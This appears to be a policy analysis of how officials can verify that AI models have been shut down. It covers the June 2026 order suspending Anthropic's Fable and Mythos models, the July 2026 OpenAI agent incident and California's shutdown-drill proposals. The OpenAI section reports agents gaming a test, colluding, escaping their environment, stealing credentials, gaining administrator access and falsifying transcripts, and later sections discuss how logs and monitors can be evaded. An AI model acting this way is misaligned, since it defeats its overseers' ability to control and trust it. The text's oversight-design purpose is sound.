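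Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", because using a model remotely is not an export, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. If he was right, Anthropic could have complied while keeping Fable online worldwide. Anthropic read the letter broadly, so nobody had to settle the question that evening. A developer more worried about lost revenue might have read it narrowly and kept the model online, and officials could not have been sure that this violated the order.

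### What showed that the models were off

The first evidence was Anthropic's public statement that it was removing access for all users. A false statement would have been risky because hundreds of millions of people could check it by trying the model, but the statement came from the company under the order.

The AWS notice came from another company with its own records. AWS was also a more credible source than most cloud platforms would be, because Amazon had raised the alarm about Fable and so had little reason to cover up a failed shutdown, although it also had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. But AWS reported only what Anthropic had asked it to do, and did not say that it had finished. The notice also did not cover Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, where Fable had been available too.

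Failed requests were more direct evidence. APIYI published the error that its calls to Fable on AWS returned. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) says the web-hosting company Netlify reported early on 13 June that requests to Fable through its service were failing. A ServeTheHome reviewer found Fable unavailable in both the API and the desktop app (*Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). One error proves little, since an overloaded server can also make requests fail. These failures were convincing because several unconnected users had them at around the same time, just after Anthropic announced the suspension.

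Status notices can be misread, though. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable returned. An official who relied on that notice could have concluded that the model was back.

At least one outside monitor, described in AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, tried Fable every five minutes, or 288 rounds a day. It used both Anthropic's own interface and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. If one request in a hundred had still been getting through at random, a day of these tests would have had about a 94 per cent chance of detecting it. The tests would not have detected access that was open only to certain customers. Users noticed quickly when the model came back. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that Fable was responding on AWS on 1 July.

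Almost none of this helps verify that Mythos 5 was off. AWS had offered it only to a small group of customers who already had an earlier version, Mythos Preview (AWS, 2026), so anyone else who sent it a request would have got an error on 11 June as well as on 13 June. The public evidence that Mythos 5 was off consists mainly of statements by Anthropic and AWS. A regulator could have strengthened it by asking a few of the approved customers to try using the model.

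There is even less evidence about use inside Anthropic. The order barred the company's foreign employees from the models but left its American staff free to use them. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter to block Amazon's technique, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, tested the old and new safeguards. Testing of this kind normally involves sending requests to the model behind the filter, so some copies of Fable were probably running throughout. The order allowed the model to run, so chip use or power draw could not have shown whether Anthropic was complying.

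No public record shows that the government checked whether the models were off. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested its safeguards but mentioned no test of the shutdown. At the July hearing, the reported questions to Kessler were about why and how Commerce had issued the order. Four members sent Lutnick twelve questions in a U.S. House of Representatives (2026) letter of 18 June, but none was about how the department knew that access had ended. Five weeks later, one of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the bill that would require such a check. In August, five senators made nine requests for information in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to the administration, and they did not ask how it knew either.

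Officials may well have checked privately. Trying Fable would have taken them a few minutes, and the outage was so obvious that they may have seen no need to check further. Checking on Mythos 5 and the foreign employees would have required a proper inquiry, and if Commerce conducted one, it has not published the result.

The usual methods of export enforcement would have been of limited use. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that officials normally track goods by serial number and visit the places where buyers keep them, and argues that a cloud model offers no inventory to count and no site to visit. This is slightly overstated, because the weights sit on machines in particular data centres, which inspectors could visit. But inspectors would learn where the model was, and the order concerned who was using it.

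### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. R Street notes that people sign up with an email address and a form that does not ask for their nationality, and a commercial virtual private network can disguise where they are. Location would have been the wrong test anyway, because the order covered foreigners living in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the legal definition of a "foreign person" as someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, or an organisation incorporated abroad. Anthropic would therefore have needed to know users' immigration status as well as their nationality.

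Business customers made the problem harder because when a company builds Fable into its own software, Anthropic receives requests from the company's account and may not know which employee typed them. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that foreign staff might be using the models indirectly through internal tools and automated agents. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Even perfect checks on who could use Fable would not have stopped an American from forwarding its answers to a colleague abroad.

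R Street's description of compliance as "completely impossible" is accurate only for the short term. A developer could collect identity documents, as banks do, and ask business customers to certify their staff, but it could not do this for hundreds of millions of people in one evening.

Cutting off everyone made the public part of the shutdown much easier to verify. Once Anthropic had announced that nobody had access, any customer who got an answer from Fable could have shown that the announcement was wrong. The request logs should also have contained no answers to customers.

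If Anthropic had blocked only foreigners, officials would have needed to know a user's nationality before treating an answer from the models as evidence of a violation. If the filter had wrongly let through one foreign user in a hundred, officials would have needed about 300 foreign testers with separate accounts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such mistake, because the filter would probably have treated the same person the same way each time. The testers would also have had to resemble real users, including foreign engineers at American firms and people connecting through American addresses. The logs would have contained many lawful requests, and auditors could have identified the unlawful ones only with nationality data, which Anthropic did not have.

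The blanket shutdown took the models away from Americans whom the order did not concern, including security teams that used them to find flaws in their own systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. A blanket shutdown is easy to check, but that is a weak reason to cut off so many people for long.

The partial restoration suggests a better compromise. Lutnick's letter of 26 June dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic then had to switch on certain accounts instead of sorting individuals by nationality, and an auditor could compare those accounts with the annex in an afternoon.

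### The customers who kept Mythos Preview

The shutdown did not cover every version of Mythos. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had given about 200 organisations, including the US government, access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Some of them still had access after the order. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that the industrial-security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco confirmed this to Bloomberg. The EU agency ENISA had been about to join the programme, but Anthropic told it after the order that it would not get access.

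The order's wording probably did not cover Mythos Preview. Harvard Law Review quotes the letter as requiring a licence for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", and Mythos Preview was an older version with its own name. Anthropic announced on the first evening that its other models were unaffected. heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* also concludes that the companies probably had earlier versions that the order did not cover.

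The opposite reading rests on another phrase in the letter, "the Mythos or Fable models", which could cover any model called Mythos. The phrase is more likely shorthand for the two models Lutnick had named in full, but a company facing criminal penalties might not want to rely on that interpretation.

Anthropic's treatment of its customers doesn't fully fit either reading. If the order didn't cover Mythos Preview, Anthropic could lawfully have given it to ENISA. If the order did cover it, Cisco could lawfully keep it only by excluding its foreign employees, and there is no report that Cisco did so. In The Next Web's view, the pattern follows the export rule, since American firms had access and a European agency did not. Anthropic may instead have been cautious about giving a foreign body new access during a dispute with the government, or it may have planned to give ENISA a newer version.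 It declined to explain its decisions to Bloomberg.

The continued access therefore looks like a gap in the order rather than a breach of it. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and officials had been alarmed by similar abilities in Fable. Commerce might have exempted Mythos Preview deliberately, because leaving it with 200 chosen organisations was much less risky than leaving Fable with the public. But the published wording does not show such an exemption, so an auditor who found Mythos Preview running at Cisco would have had to ask Commerce what the order meant.

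An auditor would also have had trouble telling from outside whether "Mythos Preview" was the older model or a suspended one under an exempt name. Tests that identify a model from its answers may help, and the order can make this easier by defining the model by more than its name.

### Wording that officials can check

The June letter left four matters open or defined them in ways that were hard to check.

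| Matter | The June order | Wording that would be easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Two product names, with a looser short form | A hash of the weights, all product names and aliases, and a clear statement on previews and derived versions |
| Customers | Every "foreign person", wherever located | All customers, or all except those on a list of accounts |
| Staff | Foreign employees barred, others free to use the models | Named staff, permitted tasks and a log of each use |
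| Timing | Immediate effect | A deadline for each platform, and a report of when the last request got through |

The order must also cover derived versions, because even a little extra training changes the hash. It would need an exception for repairs, since Anthropic's new filter was effectively a condition of Fable's return. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An order could give them access for that purpose and require Anthropic to record each session. In June, by contrast, neither of Anthropic's two public posts described how the company kept its foreign staff away from the models during the two weeks before Lutnick exempted those employees.

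An order should also require the developer to tell officials what happens to requests for the suspended model. Some software sends a request to a substitute when the requested model is unavailable. A tester might then get an answer from another model and report that the shutdown had failed. In June, requests through APIYI and Netlify failed outright, which left less room for this mistake. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check their settings for such substitutions and to keep records of when their access ended and which model replaced the suspended one. Those records would help a regulator because thousands of customers hold them and the developer cannot alter them.

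## The OpenAI agent incident of July 2026 and the logs Congress did not receive

In June, anyone with an account could confirm that Fable was off by sending it a request. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Outsiders could not check the main model involved by sending it a request, because OpenAI ran it only inside the company. Most of the evidence about when the agents stopped is in OpenAI's logs. Twenty-nine members of the House of Representatives asked the company to release the logs, and it did not.

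### From the first warnings to the last checkpoint

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents looked for ways to pass the test without solving its tasks, some of which may have been impossible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. It found that roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

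The dates below come from OpenAI's report, except that the entry for 16 July comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in earlier research runs reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' messages, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After a second alert, OpenAI repairs the affected software and resumes testing |
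| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI system |
| 19 July | An alert shows suspicious activity in OpenAI's own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |
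| 23 July | OpenAI has reports that all work with the research model's family is shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference with the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI identifies and shuts down one more checkpoint from the same family |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. If a regulator had asked on 23 July whether the model family was off, OpenAI could have wrongly said yes in good faith. The remaining checkpoint had little traffic, so a check of total chip use would probably have missed it too. OpenAI found this checkpoint six days late, even though it had full access to its own systems and strong reasons to search them.

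### The 30-minute rule

In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI has since reversed that default for the most severe alerts. Automated monitors check the agents' reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. A severe alert pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. Even if everyone followed the rule, nearly an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

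OpenAI also described this process in a letter to Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, which Casar dates to 31 August and The Next Web to 2 September. The company is working on a way to end a test automatically if paged staff do not respond. Its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Agents like these can do a lot in thirty minutes. According to OpenAI's timeline for 11 July, 29 minutes after an agent first uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face, agents were sharing the company's production credentials. OpenAI argues that its present monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it had already studied and used to improve them.

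The rule's main benefit to a regulator is the record it should leave of when the alert arrived, who answered and when they gave the command to pause. Automatic shutdown would remove the wait for a person to respond. Officials would still need evidence that the command took effect and that it covered more than the experiment that triggered the alert.

### The request for the logs

Casar and Matsui, both Democrats, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, asking the company to release the logs publicly and answer 23 questions by 24 August (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). One question was when OpenAI had fully stopped the agent. Others concerned a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests.

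OpenAI replied but did not provide the logs. Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September. By his account, OpenAI had pointed him to its conference presentation, its published reports and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Neither Casar nor The Next Web reports a reason for withholding the logs. Commercial secrecy may have been a reason, since OpenAI cited intellectual property when it let METR publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The logs also contain attack methods and stolen credentials that would be dangerous to publish. These are good reasons not to put the raw logs online, but much weaker reasons not to let officials read them in confidence. The members of Congress might have had a stronger case if they had asked for confidential access.

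They also could not compel an answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but a letter from individual members has no legal force.

METR's investigation could not replace the logs as evidence about the shutdown. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They could request data but could not search the company's systems, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. METR praised the company's openness, and OpenAI twice invited the team back to see more data. But the agreed scope ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI blocked the test, and excluded the company's own response. METR could not query the research model, and the team had no way to check OpenAI's statement that its own researchers could not use it either.

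In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter that questioned the limits on the METR investigation and cited researchers' discovery of nearly 20,000 posts as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also opened an inquiry that month and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked for the agents' traces in July (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*). There is no public sign that OpenAI has released the logs to either senator or to Delangue.

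### What the logs could show

An agent works in a loop. Its program sends the model a request, the model returns a command, a machine runs the command, and the program adds the result to its next request. Each part of the loop can leave its own record, and an investigator who wants to know when the agent stopped would look for the last entry in each record.

| Record | What the last entry shows | What may continue afterwards |
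|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model | When the agent last received an answer | Programs it has already started |
| Commands in the test environment | Its last action there | Its actions on other machines |
| Outgoing network traffic | Its last known contact with the internet | Programs it left on outside servers |
| Use of passwords and keys | When a known credential last worked | Use of credentials nobody knows it has |
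| Job scheduler | When the developer ended the run | Copies started outside the scheduler |

The last entry in a log is good evidence of when an agent stopped only if the recording continued after that entry. METR found that many transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents thought and did, ended at the same point early on 12 July, although the agents had started at different times. METR does not know why. The runs may have ended then, or the recording may have stopped while the agents kept running.

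The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. The estimates were good enough to reconstruct an attack that lasted days, but they would be less useful for deciding whether an agent stopped just before or just after a deadline.

Most of the transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' virtual machines had been reset. To estimate how much was missing, METR randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main message board. A regulator could use the same method after a shutdown, for example by checking whether each of the cloud platform's network records has a matching entry in the developer's logs.

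Deliberate changes to logs are harder to find than gaps. The agents believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts, so they had a motive to falsify them. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, METR found that the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both findings can be right if the entries were misleading when written and the logs preserved them accurately.

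Logs kept on a system that an agent controls are weak evidence about that agent, even when the developer is completely honest. OpenAI copied the message board's contents on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR saw no successful deletion but could not rule one out. Agents also read credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool on 19 July.

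### Making later changes detectable

A developer can make its logs harder to alter by storing them in an append-only system, which accepts new entries but has no command for changing or deleting old ones. This prevents careless edits and keeps many agents from tampering with the logs, but it does not stop an administrator who can replace the storage system.

A hash chain makes such a replacement detectable. The logging software computes a hash from each new entry together with the previous hash. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry and *H* the hash function, then

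*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Altering entry 500 changes hash 500, which changes hash 501, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who recomputes the chain will see where it stops matching.

But anyone who controls the whole log can alter entry 500 and recompute every later hash, so the developer has to send the newest hash regularly to someone outside the company, such as the regulator. Suppose the developer with sites in Ohio and Oregon sends one every minute, and at 3:15 an engineer restarts part of the agent fleet. By 3:16 the regulator has a hash that depends on the restart entry. If the engineer deletes that entry at 4:00, the log will no longer produce the hash the regulator holds. If the developer sends hashes even when nothing is happening, they also serve as the regular signal that the logging still works.

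A hash reveals practically nothing about a log's contents, which makes this arrangement useful in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's logs. A company could deposit hashes during an incident and keep the logs private. If Congress obtained the logs a year later, it could check whether they had changed since the deposit. But a hash cannot restore a deleted entry. Recovering one requires an outside party to hold a full copy of the logs, which the developer could encrypt to protect its secrets as long as someone else could release the key.

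None of these methods proves that an event entered the log. If nobody connected a pool of chips in Oregon to the logging system, the chain will be intact but contain nothing about those chips. OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the tests that led to the July incident, so even a protected archive of their alerts would have contained no alerts from those tests. A false entry also gets a valid hash, and the chain preserves it. To find events that nobody logged, investigators need records from another source, such as hardware measurements or another company's logs.

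### What Hugging Face's records added

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own telemetry and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Its first analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events. A later reconstruction, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's records, so it could not have edited them to support its own account. However, the later reconstruction was not wholly independent of the agents, because it drew on agent logs from an outside code sandbox.

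At first Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it. It found out on 20 July, when it compared evidence with OpenAI. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored on another company's service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the same storage account and an OpenAI network address. The match was strong evidence because each company had found its part separately.

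The victim's records are less useful for showing that an agent has stopped. The actions Hugging Face recovered end on the afternoon of 13 July, but OpenAI says agents were attacking its own infrastructure as late as 19 July. A regulator who relied on Hugging Face's records alone could have concluded that the activity ended almost a week before it did.

Stopping the test on 13 July would also not have removed everything the agents had set up. They had taken control of a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and were using a storage account at another company. OpenAI could not switch off either by stopping its own machines. Inside OpenAI, agents running on a different model later found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

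Verifying that an incident like this had ended would require a list of the accounts, credentials and programs the agents had touched, and confirmation from each outside company that nothing was still active. Casar asked how OpenAI could be sure it had identified every unauthorised action, and in his September letter he listed that question among those still unanswered.

### Whether the Kill Switch Act would have applied

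The published dates make it hard to apply the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing to the whole incident. Agents were outside the controlled environment from 8 July, three days before they compromised Hugging Face. Some earlier unauthorised activity, in May, happened during training, which is not obviously a test.

The research model was unreleased, but GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and agents running on Sol copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The government could base an order on Sol's part in the incident, although OpenAI would answer that the tested version lacked the safeguards in the version it sells.

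Loss of control fits best among the bill's four kinds of incident, because the agents pursued goals that OpenAI did not intend. Concealment fits less well because, although the agents falsified records, OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers as well as the automated scorer.

Even if the bill had been law, an order would probably have come too late to protect Hugging Face. The bill gives developers 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July if the period started with the alert of 27 June, or on 4 August if it started on 20 July. The attack was already under way on 12 July. An order on 21 July could still have helped with verification. If OpenAI had confirmed compliance on 23 July, CISA would have had to check the claim while the last checkpoint was still running, and could have subpoenaed the logs.

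## California's plan to test shutdown measures in advance

OpenAI found the last running checkpoint of its research model's family six days after receiving reports that the whole family was off. A developer that had practised the shutdown would probably have had a better list of its running copies. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that large developers prepare plans for containing dangerous models, that independent auditors test those plans, and that the state be able to order a shutdown in an emergency. California has passed laws about who may audit AI companies, but no state law yet requires developers to hire an auditor or maintain a shutdown control.

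### From a vetoed bill to the November report

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a full shutdown before they began training, and to hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but it does not require a shutdown control. An earlier version of SB 53 required a yearly independent audit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), but the enacted law does not. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims,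 and argues that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 begin to build that system. SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organization (IVO). According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency designates IVOs as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems or models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

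On 18 September, after the summer's incidents, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*. It brought forward the deadlines in both laws and asked the agency to study several more measures, including a "kill switch" for frontier models, whose effectiveness an IVO would verify on an ongoing basis, and a requirement that large developers have IVOs on site in their laboratories. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The agency responded on 18 November with an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, prepared with four outside experts and Cal OES.

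| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Bearing on a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Would have required a shutdown capability and yearly audits |
| SB 53 | In force | Requires incident reports but no shutdown control |
| SB 813 | Law; criteria for IVOs due by 1 May 2027 | Creates expert auditors but no duty to hire one |
| AB 1405 | Law; groundwork for the registry due by 1 December 2027 | Sets standards of conduct for auditors |
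| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendation | Proposes tested containment plans and state shutdown orders |
| AB 1 | Bill | Would let Cal OES suspend a model's training, use or release |

SB 813 itself gave the agency until 1 January 2028. The faster timetable requires the agency to publish its criteria and application requirements by May 2027. Auditors then have to apply, so there will probably be no designated IVO to run a test before the middle of 2027.

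Newsom leaves office in January. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. When the new legislature met on 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would also have the state assign evaluators to large developers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws on developing AI models. If Congress passed it as written, it could block much of California's plan.

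### The Risk Containment Protocol

The November report recommends that each large developer have a Risk Containment Protocol, a plan for stopping or isolating a model that has become dangerous. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that the plan would have several layers instead of a single on-off switch. The developer could intervene at the level of compute, agents, internal access and deployment.

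At the level of compute, the developer with sites in Ohio and Oregon could stop the jobs that run the model on its chips. At the level of agents, it could halt the research fleet and cancel the fleet's passwords and keys. It could restrict internal access by preventing employees from loading or querying the weights, and restrict deployment by closing the endpoints that customers use, including those on the cloud platform. A plan with all these layers covers the internal copies that an order about "users" would miss. Auditors can also check the results from one layer against those from another. If every endpoint is closed but chip use in Oregon has hardly fallen, they know to investigate what is still running there.

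An IVO would test the protocol, and a senior company officer would certify it. The certificate would give a named executive a personal reason to ask the engineers difficult questions. It would be weaker evidence about an actual shutdown, because the officer cannot know when signing what the company will be running months later.

In an emergency the state could order an immediate shutdown, and the order would stand while a court reviewed it, much as an order under the federal bill would stand while the developer asked for reconsideration. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. If legislators write that condition into law, officials may have to check the developer's account before they issue an order as well as afterwards. A developer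 that reported it had already contained the model could argue that it had not refused and that the state therefore had no ground for an order. Legislators could avoid this dispute by letting the state order a shutdown whenever it cannot confirm that the model is contained.

The report also considers a role for internet and power companies. Cutting off service might help against a developer that refused to act, but it would make verification harder. Without an internet connection, a site could not serve customers or send telemetry to officials, but agents inside could keep working on its local network. Cutting the power could damage logs, and backup generators could keep the site running. These companies would be more useful as witnesses, because they could report whether the site's power use or traffic fell when the developer claimed to have stopped the model.

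Many leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, so a state order could apply to them. But California's inspectors have no authority to enter a data centre in Ohio or Oregon. The IVO would need the developer's permission to test those sites and the cloud company's permission to test the platform. The state could require developers to obtain that permission in advance for their protocol to be valid.

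### How an auditor could run a drill

The auditors would start a shutdown drill by asking the developer to list every place where the model runs or could quickly start running, including test systems, research copies and machines that other companies operate. They would then compile a second list from evidence such as cloud invoices, network records and chip deliveries, without looking at the first.

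Comparing the two lists gives an estimate of how many groups of machines both have missed. Suppose the developer lists 40 groups, the auditors find 30, and 27 are on both lists. The developer's list contains 90 per cent of the groups the auditors found. If it also contains 90 per cent of all groups, the total is 40 ÷ 0.9, or about 44. The two lists together name 43, so probably one or two groups are still missing. This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a group more likely to be on the other. A deliberately hidden group will probably be missing from both lists, and the estimate will then be too low.

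The auditors would choose when to trigger the switch. One or two executives would need to know in advance so that they could stop the drill if it endangered anyone, but the engineers on duty would not know. With a week's notice, a developer could correct its lists and put its best people on the shift. The auditors would then see only how well a shutdown can go with preparation, and would not learn how it would go at an inconvenient time, such as three in the morning on a holiday.

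For each group of machines, the auditors would record when the command arrived, when the group refused new requests, when it returned its last answer and when the weights left the chips' memory. The slowest group determines the shutdown time. If 39 groups stop in five minutes and one carries on for three hours, the shutdown took three hours, even though the average is about nine minutes.

The auditors would then look for anything still running. They would send requests to every known endpoint, compare chip use with the developer's job records, and check whether agents were still carrying out instructions they had received before the model stopped. To test the search itself, they might also, with an executive's consent, start ten harmless copies in places not on the developer's list and see how many the developer's engineers find. If the engineers found eight, they might have about a one in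 five chance of missing a real copy in a similar place, although ten copies are too few for a precise figure.

Next, the auditors would test whether the model could be restarted without authorisation. An auditor could ask an engineer with ordinary permissions to load the weights from a backup, or to submit last week's deployment file under another project's name. The developer should block the attempt and alert someone responsible. The auditors would also leave the shutdown switch on for several hours to see whether software that replaces stopped programs brought copies back.

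They would record every failure with its cause, the repair and the date of the retest. A failure should stay in the record even if an engineer repaired it within minutes. An official later checking a real shutdown would want to know that the Oregon pool for long inputs was once left running, and would look there first.

A full drill on a popular model would interrupt service for all its customers. The developer could reduce the disruption by stopping one site at a time. If it stopped the Ohio site, its software would probably send Ohio's requests to Oregon, so customers would notice little. But the drill would show only that Ohio can stop, not that the whole service can. A complete test would be less disruptive when a developer retires an old version, which it has to remove everywhere anyway. The auditors could ask it to use the emergency procedure for the removal.

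### What a passed drill leaves open

A successful drill shows that a developer was able to stop its model on a particular day, but after an order, officials need to know whether it has actually done so. A developer with a reliable shutdown switch can decide not to use it, or can exempt a research project that it considers too valuable to interrupt. It also has a much stronger reason to cheat than it did in the drill, because an order may take the model away for months instead of an hour.

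The system will also have changed by the time a real order arrives. If the developer passes a drill in March, signs a contract with a second cloud company in May and receives an order in September, the March inventory will not include the new platform. A drill that stops everyone's access does not test whether the developer can exclude only some users, which was the difficulty in the Anthropic order of June 2026. No inventory would list an agent that has copied itself to an unknown server, and a capable model might recognise a drill and behave better than it would in an emergency.

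A few successful drills are also weak evidence that a shutdown switch is reliable, although a failed drill can reveal a fault. A switch that fails one time in five would still have about a 41 per cent chance of passing four quarterly drills in a row (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

The tests would help verification mainly by giving officials a recent inventory, the names of the responsible engineers and a record of how the machines behaved during a real stop. If chip use in Ohio fell by 60 per cent within ten minutes in March but only by 20 per cent in September, the developer would have to explain the difference. There might be an innocent reason, such as other models having taken over the chips, but officials would know what to ask within the first hour.

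### How much an audit can assure

Auditors' confidence can vary widely depending on what they can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make these differences clear. They range from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. At higher levels, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

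These levels can be used to judge how much assurance a shutdown drill gives. An auditor who arrives on an agreed date and reads the developer's records can find honest mistakes, which fits the lower levels. An unannounced drill with records from the cloud company gives more assurance. AAL-4 is the level meant for detecting a hidden deployment and falsified records, so a regulator that relied on an audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 would have little protection against false compliance. A state that requires drills should therefore specify which level they must reach. Otherwise a developer could present a certificate from a limited audit as proof of far more than the audit checked.

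### Evaluators inside the company

Two developers have already let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six members of METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

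Such people could witness an actual shutdown, and they might be the only outsiders who could if the company uses the model only internally. An evaluator with an employee's access could send the model requests before and after the order, watch the list of running jobs, and ask the research team what had happened to its agents. METR's investigators did not have this opportunity in the July incident.

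An evaluator would also need read-only access to the system that assigns work to chips, because a failed request may mean only that the company has closed the evaluator's account. Staffing would also limit monitoring. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least five people working 40 hours a week, so a team of six could cover little more than one post and could not also watch data centres in Ohio and Oregon and a cloud platform.

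The company's rights to redact and delay would matter more during a shutdown than in ordinary research. A two-week delay does little harm to a paper about a model's abilities, but a report that the agent fleet is still running is almost useless two weeks late. The company might also consider the fleet's existence confidential and redact it. The remedy is to let the company keep these rights over what the public reads, but require the evaluator to give officials an unredacted account within hours.

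Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. But those examiners work for the government, report to a regulator and have a legal right to see the bank's records, while METR's staff work for a nonprofit and are at Anthropic by agreement. If a company withdrew their access on the day of a shutdown order, officials would have a warning but would not learn from it what was running. A law based on the proposal in Newsom's order could give on-site IVOs a right to remain.

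### Independence, capacity, secrecy and cost

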